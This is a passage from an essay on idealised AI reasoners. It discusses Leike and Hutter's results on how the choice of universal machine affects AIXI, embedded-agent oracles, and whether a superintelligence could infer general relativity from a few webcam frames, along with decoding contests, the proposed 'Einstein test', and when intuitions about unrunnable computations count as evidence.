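How reassuring this is depends on the interpreter's length. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the bound rises from about 347 to at most 520 for a 1,000-bit source, and from about 3.5 to at most 177 for a 10-bit source. Both increases become negligible over an unending sequence, but they may be all that matters over a short one. The interpreter can also be arbitrarily long, because the definition of a universal machine allows one on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Solomonoff induction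 on such a machine is not guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ errors.

For AIXI, the theorems prove that the choice of prior can do lasting damage and that no invariance theorem is possible. The main example is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, meaning a rule that fixes the agent's action after every history, such as sitting still. This prior gives a very high weight to one added environment. That environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from it.

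Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the punishing environment has 99 per cent of the weight. Moving then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01. If sitting still is worth 0.02, the agent will sit still, even in a world where moving would earn it 0.9. It can't discover this by sitting still, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture then predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes's rule leaves the weight at 99 per cent. The agent will move only if the expected reward of sitting still becomes very low. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of the theorem in which each environment has its own punishing counterpart with a much higher weight, so the result doesn't depend on treating the whole mixture as a single environment.

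Leike and Hutter estimate that a program for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one in this example. That difference would raise the convergence bound for a predictor by about 2.4, but it can keep an agent in its chair for the rest of its life.

The same result holds for any computable policy, not just sitting still, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above the chosen threshold. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the policy could be one that gets every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI would follow it and average one third per bit, while someone tossing a coin would average one half. The exception is when the agent cares only about its next reward, because later punishment cannot then deter it, and AIXI does succeed at prediction.

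Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. They construct a machine on which the first $m$ bits of every program scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All scramblings have equal weight, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. Its behaviour therefore depends only on how it breaks ties.

These constructions also undermine the Legg-Hutter score, because it uses the same kind of weights. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the ordinary weights, and some other weights make "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. The upper limit that Genewein and colleagues place on superintelligence therefore holds only relative to a choice of machine.

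Pareto optimality does not single out AIXI either. Hutter proved in 2002 that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every policy, including one that does nothing. Suppose a rival gets more reward than a foolish policy in some environment. At some point in that environment, the two choose different actions. There is also a computable environment that leads to the same point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the foolish policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it is not at least as good in every environment.

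Leike and Hutter conclude that, over all computable environments, AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence but say it may still serve as a gold standard. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Hutter had previously argued that AIXI was optimal.

### Replies to the negative results

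One could object that nobody would choose a machine with a built-in threat of eternal punishment, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. They hope the examples will help in the search for a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and a reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine might even pass this test when its policy is simple, because the interpreter takes seven bits in one direction and a fairly short program in the other.

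Programmers have a sense of which languages are natural, and it is probably a reasonable guide. Most would reject the dogmatic machine at once. But accepting this judgement about languages means that part of the case for AIXI rests on intuition. The judgement is also too coarse to settle whether an interpreter between two natural languages should count as 100 bits or 1,000, a difference that matters a great deal when data are scarce.

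Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The convergence theorem supports this for prediction, since enough data will outweigh the influence of any fixed interpreter. But an agent also needs data about what happens when it departs from its habits. A dogmatic agent could watch the world indefinitely while keeping to its habits and gather no evidence against the punishing environment.

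Exploration can supply such data. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that adds deliberate experiments to Bayesian planning. Its average shortfall from the best possible performance tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine sets the prior. However, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An average shortfall that tends to zero is also a weak standard, because the agent can meet it by falling into a trap. Once the agent is stuck somewhere with low rewards, even the best possible policy earns little, so the shortfall is small.

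Bayesian agents do approach the best possible performance in a class of environments where mistakes are reversible, meaning the agent can always get back to where it was, provided it plans far enough ahead. Leike and Hutter mention this class as a notable exception to their results. Anyone relying on this exception has to argue that the real environment is similar, which is doubtful for an agent that can be destroyed.

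### An agent inside its world

Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, so *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)* compares AIXI to a Cartesian dualist, someone who believes, as Descartes did, that the mind is separate from the physical world.

Because AIXI cannot represent itself, the convergence theorem also doesn't apply to it in a world that contains an AIXI. The theorem requires a grain of truth, which means that the agent's hypotheses must include the true world, and AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains an AIXI. One cannot simply add the missing hypothesis.

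Two agents that predict each other run into a similar problem even without AIXI. Suppose each has a list of policies the other might follow, and uses that list to work out its own best policy. If Alice's best policy isn't on Bob's list, Bob can add it. But this changes his predictions and may change his best policy, which may then be missing from Alice's list. When she adds it, her best policy may change too. To avoid this, each agent's list must already contain the best policy that the other works out from its own list.

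The reflective oracle, an idea from 2015, removes this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print a 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always gave a fixed answer, this would lead to the contradiction that Turing used. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, and either answer is acceptable. Researchers used such oracles to define versions of AIXI whose environments can contain other AIXIs, but these agents were still not part of the world they were predicting.

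Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, treat the agent as part of the universe it predicts. Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent also predicts its own behaviour. They define a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictor, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 0.3. Each answer roughly halves the range in which a probability can lie, so about ten questions fix it to within a thousandth. The universes may contain agents that consult this oracle, and the predictor is a weighted average over all such universes. The predictor and the oracle are therefore defined in terms of each other, and the central theorem proves that a consistent pair exists. The predictor's predictions then converge in any universe of this kind, including ones that contain agents like itself.

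The change affects what the ideal agent does as well as what it can represent. Meulemans and colleagues let the agent treat its own choice as evidence about the world. When two identical copies of the agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. Classical game theory recommends defection because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents' cooperation follows from adopting evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only what an action brings about. A reader can accept the theorem without accepting evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues chose partly because it allows more ways to cooperate and partly because it suits present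 AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

This answers the complaint that AIXI cannot describe a world with itself in it. It makes premise 1 more plausible for reasoners that are part of their surroundings, but it does not support the closeness premise. The theorem does not require the oracle to be computable, and the predictor still depends on the choice of machine. Agents can also ask the new oracle only a limited number of questions before each action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas the older reflective oracles allow planning without limit.

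### What the theorems leave to intuition

Someone who accepts every theorem above, and who wants to conclude that a real machine would learn a particular thing from particular data, needs several further premises. Unless they have other evidence, they will have to supply these by intuition:

- Whatever produces the data is computable, and its description is short compared with the amount of data. Most scientists accept that a computer could simulate any physical process, though Roger Penrose has disputed it. How short the description is, nobody knows.
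- The language that sets the prior is a natural one, and the interpreter between it and other natural languages is short enough to ignore.
- The reasoner gets the thing in question right early on. The convergence bound limits the total error and leaves open when the errors occur.
- The data contain the information needed to settle the matter, and an agent can collect whatever is missing before it makes an irreversible mistake.
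- Doing well on average over all computable worlds goes with doing well in this one.
- A machine with limited time and memory would come close enough to the ideal for the conclusion to survive.

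## Could an ideal reasoner infer general relativity from a falling apple?

General relativity is the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In it, matter curves space and time, and falling objects follow the curvature. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of this theory by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. His claim is specific enough to check against physics, which makes it a good test of the step from claims about ideal reasoners to claims about real ones.

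People often remember the claim as stronger than it was. Yudkowsky allowed that general relativity might rank below Newton's mechanics, but said it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that the machine might guess it from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. In 2022 a writer on LessWrong recalled him as saying that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a single frame, called this "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense", and apologised after rereading the passage. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduces a wiki summary that is weaker than the original. According to the summary, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could get principles like Galileo's from one or two frames. Galileo's law, that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, is a much more limited result than general relativity.

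Taken literally, the claim is almost empty for Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before any data arrive. A computable version of general relativity is under consideration before the first frame. The claim has content only for a machine that can attend to a limited number of hypotheses, and then the theory's share of the probability matters. Let $\ell_G$ be the length in bits of a program that predicts the frames using general relativity, and $\ell_N$ the length of one that uses Newton's theory. If both predict the frames equally well, the ratio of their weights is

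$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{frames})}{P(N \mid \text{frames})} = 2^{-(\ell_G-\ell_N)}$$

If relativity takes 10 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it has about a thousandth of the weight, and a machine might well consider it. If it takes 100 more bits, it has less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the weight. More frames don't change the ratio unless they show something the two theories predict differently.

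### What three frames record

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a rebuttal. He read the passage as saying that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. He acknowledged it could also mean that the machine would merely invent the equations, as mathematicians invent geometries nobody has a use for. But he thought it mattered more whether the frames supported conclusions the machine could use.

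titotal conceded quite a lot. The first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second, a reasoner could notice that markings near the middle of the red patch move further than those near its edge, and that some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that its speed is changing.

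Measuring an acceleration requires at least three positions. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third, so it falls about 11 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first. If a pixel covers one millimetre and each position is accurate to half a pixel, this difference can be wrong by up to 2 millimetres, or nearly a fifth. The machine would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the physicists have to make a major change to their theory when they see the third grid.

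Later frames of the same fall add less and less information. titotal asks what frame 2,001 would reveal that the first 2,000 had not. He also points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on gives hardly more information than a cheap one would in the same conditions.

The apple's motion provides no evidence for choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's. By the third frame the apple is falling at about 0.65 metres per second, and relativistic corrections that depend on speed are of the order of $v^2/c^2$, or about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. Over a fall of 22 millimetres, they would change its position by less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Any evidence for relativity would have to come from something else in the frames.

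### Other laws that fit

Even Newton's law of gravity goes well beyond what the frames show. It states that masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move closer together. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, several billion times weaker than a gentle breeze. He then miscalculates how far they would move, giving about a tenth of the correct distance. Each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, which is still far too little for a webcam to detect. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the laboratory, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

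A reasoner that had seen only the apple could explain its fall in many ways. The ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, objects might have a hidden property like electric charge, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner must suppose that an object out of view is some $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture, and that its centre is millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Readers of the rebuttal replied that a superintelligence would naturally imagine a world larger than the frame, and that planets are not a strange idea once one has thought of attraction.

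They also defended the inverse-square form of Newton's law. In three dimensions, an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance, so this is a natural guess. But the video couldn't confirm it, because over one metre near the Earth's surface, gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law.

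titotal also suggests that the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. This possibility is a reason to doubt that the machine would find Newton's law, but it is very close to the idea that led Einstein to general relativity. In 1907 he realized that acceleration mimics gravity. A reasoner that noticed it couldn't tell the two apart would have made a start on the theory, but only a start, since the same video is compatible with a spaceship accelerating under Newtonian physics.

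### What Einstein had to go on

titotal names two observations that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory. One was a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers found by measuring the planet's position very precisely over a long period. The other was the bending of starlight that grazes the Sun, by 1.75 arcseconds or about one two-thousandth of a degree, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse. A video of an apple contains neither, unless the sky behind it happens to show some useful astronomy.

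But these observations did much more to confirm the theory than to suggest it. In *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind position paper, Zahavy (2026) argues that data played a small part in the discovery. When Einstein began work on gravity, the only known anomaly in Newton's theory was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Einstein was dissatisfied because physics described electromagnetism with continuous fields but gravity with a force acting at a distance, and because his 1905 special theory of relativity applied only to observers moving at constant velocity.

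This history partly supports Yudkowsky, since it shows that a person can reach general relativity even when very little data requires a new theory. One reader of the rebuttal added that Leibniz had objected to Newton's idea of absolute position on grounds that sound rather like Einstein's, long before anyone had the relevant measurements.

Einstein nevertheless started with far more than three pictures. He had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and experiments in which the speed of light stayed the same whatever the Earth's motion. Physicists had shown that gravity accelerates different bodies equally to about one part in $10^9$, while two apples on a webcam might show it to one part in ten. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped him with the geometry of curved spaces. He still needed eight years. According to Zahavy, the two men had nearly the right equations in 1913 but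 dropped them because Grossmann wrongly concluded that they didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak fields. Einstein took two more years to return to them. A faster reasoner could probably have avoided that delay, because finding the mistake required calculation but no new observations.

Zahavy also argues that nothing would have led a machine that learned by compressing its data to look for relativity, because the errors in Newton's theory were almost zero and adding a planet was an easier fix than replacing its account of space and time. This is plausible for a system that improves its current theory in small steps. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which assigns general relativity a weight at the start and doesn't have to reach it by revising another theory.

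### Pictures made without gravity

titotal illustrated his article with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence might derive relativity from them. Near the end he revealed that both were computer graphics. The code behind them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so nobody could have recovered either from the pictures. He added that a machine can't rule out living in a simulation, and that a programmer who wanted a falling apple would use the simplest rule that worked.

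The trick shows that a picture can look right to people without containing any trace of the laws they associate with it. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about a real camera. The trick is more useful for showing where the machine's belief would come from. If a superintelligence took general relativity seriously after seeing these two pictures, its prior weights would be the reason, and it would have done the same whatever the pictures showed.

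Some readers argued that the machine's prior could legitimately narrow the candidate laws a good deal. Apples and grass depend on chemistry and probably could not exist in a world of pure Newtonian mechanics. The machine also knows that it exists and that something has sent it pictures, so it could favour laws that allow intelligent beings to evolve and build cameras. Even a rendered apple must come from a world where somebody wanted to draw one. To use this evidence, however, the machine must work out which laws lead to life, which takes far more computation than fitting a curve to the apple's fall.

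Real photographs also contain details that the rendered ones may lack. An apple with drops of water on it shows shadows, highlights and refraction, and a lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount. Some people have suggested that a reasoner might use such effects to infer the laws of light, then Maxwell's equations, and then special relativity. But a webcam records only the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, rather than a full spectrum, and an ordinary camera would normally lose fine features such as spectral lines in the noise. Proponents of this approach mostly presented it as worth investigating, and none of them worked it through from pixels to equations.

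### How long are the laws, and how long is everything else?

General relativity looks forbidding to most people, but it is short when written in the right notation. Zahavy gives Einstein's field equations as

$$R_{ik}-\tfrac12\, g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes matter and energy, and $\kappa$ is a constant. One defender of Yudkowsky's general point argued that a superintelligence would be as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry, so it might find relativity about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler. We may think Newton's theory much shorter only because we forget that flat space also needs a description. The same person declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement.

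The sceptical reply was that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating a falling apple would use a constant acceleration and ignore both theories. The defender answered that this confuses a theory's simplicity with the ease of computing its consequences. The defender is right that speed doesn't matter, because Solomonoff induction ignores running time. But its hypotheses are programs that print the observations, so the instructions for solving the equations add to their length. The choice of programming language also matters, since a difference of a few hundred bits could determine whether relativity gets a significant probability or a negligible one.

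Another commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory might fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, whereas images supply megabytes of data. Three uncompressed frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, come to about 8.3 million bytes. So the data could be thousands of times as long as the code for the laws.

However, very few of those bits depend on how things fall. A machine that already has the first two frames and a good description of the apple needs the apple's position in the third. The apple's centre could be at any of 921,600 pixels, so stating its position takes about 20 bits. A perfect law of motion could save those 20 bits and perhaps a few more for the apple's rotation. That is enough to justify a rule such as "add the same amount to the speed each time". A law that takes a thousand bits would have to save the rest by explaining the light,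 the colours or the shape of the grass.

A program that prints the frames must also contain bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that links the laws of nature to what a sensor records. It must specify a planet with an apple above it, put a camera at the right place and time, and describe how the lens and the coloured filters turn light into numbers in a certain order. As one commenter pointed out, these details are likely to be much longer than the laws, and AIXI penalises every bit equally. The commenter guessed that AIXI would therefore give more weight to somewhat more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules. For example, a hypothesis that describes the world as a grid of coloured cells, in which red patches slide downwards at increasing speed, would need almost no bridge rules.

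One commenter replied that even a megabyte of bridge rules would fit within the size of the data. That is true, but the physical hypothesis also has to outweigh the others that fit. If the coloured-grid program is 10,000 bits shorter, it has $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight. With enough varied footage, the physical description would presumably become shorter, since one set of laws would explain many different scenes. Nobody in the exchange calculated how much footage that would take. The same commenter guessed that a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest might be enough, and did not expect it to take a terabyte.

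### Enough information, but too many programs

Suppose that the frames do contain enough information, and that the correct program is exactly one kilobyte long, bridge rules included. A kilobyte is 1,024 bytes of eight bits each, so the number of candidates is

$$2^{8\times 1024}=2^{8192}\approx 10^{2466}$$

Lloyd estimates that the universe could perform about $10^{120}$ operations. If each one could test a whole program, the search would cover one candidate in $10^{2346}$. A sceptic in the 2022 discussion made a similar calculation for a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) that fits into about 64 bytes. Testing one program per atom in the universe every nanosecond for 100 billion years would cover all programs of up to about 45 bytes.

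This rules out brute force, but people don't write one-kilobyte programs by brute force either. If the program consisted of 512 pieces of 16 bits, and each piece could be checked separately, finding it would take at most $512 \times 65{,}536$ tests, or about 34 million, which a laptop could run. How long the search takes therefore depends on whether a partly correct answer is recognisably better than a wrong one.

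A file of a million zeros, encrypted with a good cipher and a secret key, has a short description consisting of the cipher, the key and the instruction to print zeros. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the file correctly. To anyone without the key, the file looks like random noise, and a nearly correct key is no better than a completely wrong one.

The falling apple lies somewhere between these cases. A reasoner predicts better when it discovers that the numbers form a picture, that the picture shows solid objects, and that the apple speeds up. After that, the apple's motion gives no sign that curved space and time would improve the predictions further. The reasoner would have to rely on mathematical elegance or on subtle clues in the light. This may be possible, but no theorem about Solomonoff induction addresses it, because Solomonoff induction never has to search.

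### Opposite intuitions

In the 2022 discussion, two people who knew a good deal about data formats had opposite intuitions. The writer called the idea magical, and a commenter replied that inferring physical laws from a single frame seemed "barely superhuman". The commenter expected that a mathematically inclined programmer with a powerful computer and enough time would manage the first steps. The programmer would discover that the file was a grid of cells with three values each, guess that the grid was a flat projection of a three-dimensional scene, and work out the shape of the lens from distorted edges. The programmer might then infer the spectrum of a hot body such as the Sun from the brightness of the three colours.

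A critic replied that the commenter already knew the conclusion and was drawing on human experience at every step. The critic asked how an alien would know what shape the edges should be, or think of sunlight at all, and argued that people invented ray tracers after learning how light behaves, with far more evidence than one picture. The commenter replied that a ray tracer needs only geometry and that "a projection of solid shapes" would be among the first million ideas to try.

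The optimist seems to have the better case on the first step, finding the grid. A frame of 921,600 pixels can have only 117 different widths, and in the correct arrangement neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The critic objected that one must also guess how many bits belong to each colour, and calculated that 64 bits can be split among four channels in 39,711 ways. But trying every combination of width and split on a million pixels would take about $5 \times 10^{12}$ simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in an hour or so. Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a later method for the general problem, which looks for order in a string of bits to find the number and size of a message's dimensions. The critic's objections are stronger for compressed video, where the bits no longer form a grid, and for raw camera files, whose layout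 depends on the hardware.

For the later steps, the optimist also predicted that if understanding a scene is the best way to compress a picture of it, the best compressors should build a model of the scene, render it and store a list of corrections. The optimist admitted that lossless photo compression does not, as far as they knew, work like this. Somebody suggested that nobody would run a cluster of processors to save 500 bits. That is a fair explanation, but it means that existing compression methods don't support the intuition either.

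### The decoding contest

Shortly afterwards, a LessWrong user looked for experimental evidence. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) gave readers a binary file and a story about a friend at NASA who had sent it without explanation. They had about two weeks to describe exactly how the file had been generated, preferably by writing a short program that reproduced it, and they could work together. The organiser wanted to know whether reasoners with limited computing power had any chance of succeeding at a task that would be trivial for Solomonoff induction.

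They solved it in two days. One participant noticed that the file made sense when read as 2,095 numbers in a standard eight-byte format. Others saw that the early numbers were simple fractions, and that a number was often followed by its negative or was half of an earlier one. The winning program has fewer than 20 lines. It starts with a list of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and works through the list from the beginning, adding new numbers at the end. At each step, it looks at the next two numbers, $x$ and $y$. If either has an absolute value greater than 2, it appends $x/2$ and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$ and moves forward two. The output matched the original file exactly.

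Blind search would have been hopeless. If the program took 300 bytes, there would be about $10^{722}$ candidates of that length. The participants succeeded because they could recognise each part of the answer separately, first the number format, then the halving, then the arithmetic. So the contest is a good counterexample to the argument that the right program can't be found simply because there are so many possible programs.

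The contest result is much weaker evidence about what a reasoner could infer from a falling apple. A reader complained that the encoding was trivial, and in *Alien message contest solution* the organiser agreed that the puzzle had been too easy. The file recorded every step of the process that made it, whereas a real observation samples a few quantities from a much larger system. The organiser still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence. People also do well with messages designed as puzzles for them. According to collinsmark, in *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, 47 teams completed a challenge to decode an imaginary signal from a distant star, but they had hints, which a falling apple doesn't provide.

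A follow-up puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, came from a program about as long as the first puzzle's that used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and arrays. Its author wanted to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs, and said it would be a shock if anyone succeeded. The program took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so even checking a correct guess would be slow. The author thought the first puzzle had been easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones.

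### The Einstein test

A different experiment would give a machine the knowledge Einstein had and see what it could derive. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a model on a discovery absent from its training data, a modern equivalent of special relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more specific test, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

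A proposal of May 2026 adds a procedure in which a committee of experts secretly chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system trains on this material, and the testers tell it which problems troubled scientists at the time. If it asks for an experiment that was feasible then, the experts supply the result. The test ends when the system claims success or gives up, and the experts compare its answer with the real discovery. The proposers warn that removing all later knowledge will be difficult, and that the testers could give away the answer by stressing facts whose importance nobody recognised until later.

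Hobbyists and researchers have begun to train language models only on old texts. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in books and newspapers from before 1905. Those texts cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained further to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay conflict with nineteenth-century physics. It scored 0.58 on an evaluation of such problems. The evaluation measures reasoning about anomalies, which falls well short of producing the theory that resolves them, and the choice of anomalies reflects what physicists learned later.

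The largest of these efforts, the 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie*, can't be used for Hassabis's test because it was trained on texts written up to the end of 1930, which include discussions of relativity. Its makers raise his question as a subject for research, as Willison notes on his weblog. Zahavy predicts that language models in general would fail. He thinks a present-day model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions but could not invent those assumptions, because Einstein found them by imagining physical situations such as falling. The Einstein test would be a way of checking this argument about how such models work.

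An observer with three frames would have far less to work with. At roughly four characters per token, 40 billion tokens make about 160 billion characters, some 20,000 times the size of the three uncompressed images. More importantly, the text contains the results of centuries of experiments, in which people had already isolated the relevant quantities, named them and found equations connecting them. A machine that passed the Einstein test would show that one can get from the physics of 1911 to general relativity by thinking, but would leave open whether one can get to the physics of 1911 from an apple.

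## When is an intuition about an unrunnable computation evidence?

Nobody can check by experiment what exact Solomonoff induction would conclude from a falling apple, and well-informed people have opposite intuitions about what even a feasible reasoner could learn from one. Some of them must be wrong, so an intuition of this kind can't settle the matter. It may still be evidence, but its strength depends on why anyone should trust intuitions at all, a question philosophers and psychologists have mostly discussed for more ordinary cases.

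### Why trust an intuition?

The philosopher Michael Huemer takes the most generous view, that if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it unless there is a reason for doubt. People already treat sight and memory this way, and anyone who tries to prove that eyesight is reliable has to use further observations. On this view, a belief based on an intuition about an unphysical computation starts with some justification but easily loses it, because equally well-informed people disagree and nobody has a feeling for the difference between $2^{400}$ programs and $2^{4000}$.

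Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that an intuition deserves no credit until someone has calibrated it, like an instrument. Galileo's contemporaries could point his telescope at a distant building, then walk over and check what they had seen. Cummins thought philosophical intuitions could never pass such a test, because calibrating them requires another way of finding the right answers, which would make the intuitions unnecessary. This seems too pessimistic, since people calibrated the telescope on buildings in order to use it on the Moon. Similarly, mathematicians can prove some facts about unrunnable computations and run small versions of others. Someone who often predicted these results correctly would have a track record, though it would still be unclear whether the cases nobody can check resemble the ones that have been checked.

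John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks thought experiments are disguised arguments. James Robert Brown, his opponent in a long debate, thinks a few of them let people grasp a law of nature directly, without new data or a deduction from old data. Brown's best-known example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavy bodies fell faster than light ones, a musket ball tied to a cannonball should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is heavier than the cannonball, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed, and many people who hear the story feel that they simply see this must be true.

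Norton replies that the contradiction is an ordinary deduction, and that the last step needs the unstated assumption that speed of fall depends only on weight. In air it also depends on shape, which is why a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one. He adds that for many thought experiments, someone can construct another that supports the opposite conclusion. People who claim to see the law directly then cannot tell which vision is faulty, whereas people with an argument can look for the false premise.

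Norton's approach is the most useful of the three for computations that nobody can run, because we can examine the premises even when we can't check the conclusion directly. The weakness of this approach is that experts sometimes recognise things they can't argue for. A doctor may see that a child is seriously ill before being able to say why. Norton could treat this as an inference from the doctor's past success, but that requires a record of success, which is what Cummins asked for.

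### What experts need in order to have good intuitions

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists looked for where they disagreed and reported that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's account of expert intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. Such intuition can be reliable only if the environment contains regular cues and the expert has had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them.

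Chess masters and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict political events years ahead do not. Their confidence doesn't show that they are right, because people feel confident in a coherent story whether or not it is true. Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals can have good intuitions about one part of their work and poor ones about another, which they called fractionated expertise.

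Mathematics is about as regular as an environment can be, so it meets the first condition, but feedback is a problem. Someone who has studied Solomonoff induction for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on proofs, since someone usually finds a faulty lemma eventually, but none on what the procedure would predict from a webcam video. They may be excellent at judging which theorems are provable but little better than a beginner at judging what the procedure would output in a particular case, even though both judgments would feel like expertise to them.

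### Poe's demonstration

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that there was a person inside the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton then on show in America. *Mechanical Turk (example)* (Yudkowsky, 2016) quotes his further claim that no machine could play chess. Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may do anything. He therefore thought the presence of a mind was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

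Using Norton's method, we can quickly find the fault in Poe's argument. Poe was right that the position on the board does not determine the opponent's next move, but he also assumed that a machine can handle only a process whose whole course is fixed in advance. The machine needs only a rule that gives a reply to whatever position it meets, such as Shannon's search, and it can take each of the opponent's moves as new data. Yudkowsky calls Poe's remark amazingly sophisticated for its time, since Poe had noticed the branching that makes chess computationally difficult, but "still entirely wrong". He attributes the mistake to the kind of confusion that unbounded analysis is meant to expose.

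Poe's essay also contains the opposite mistake. The Turk sometimes lost, and Poe took this as further evidence of a human operator. Although he believed that no machine could play chess, he argued that once somebody had found the principle for building one that could, extending that principle would let it win every game. Real programs played badly for decades after programmers understood the principle. A similar mistake is a risk in arguments from AIXI. Poe went from knowing how a task could be done to expecting nearly perfect results, and ignored the work needed in between.

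His belief in a hidden operator had much better support. He inspected the outside of the apparatus, watched how it was operated, and worked out where a person could hide.

Poe made an unwarranted assumption about all possible machines, and professional researchers still produce arguments with this kind of gap. A computer science journal published a claimed proof that nobody can solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT, much faster than by exhaustive search. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

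### The Chinese Room and the giant table

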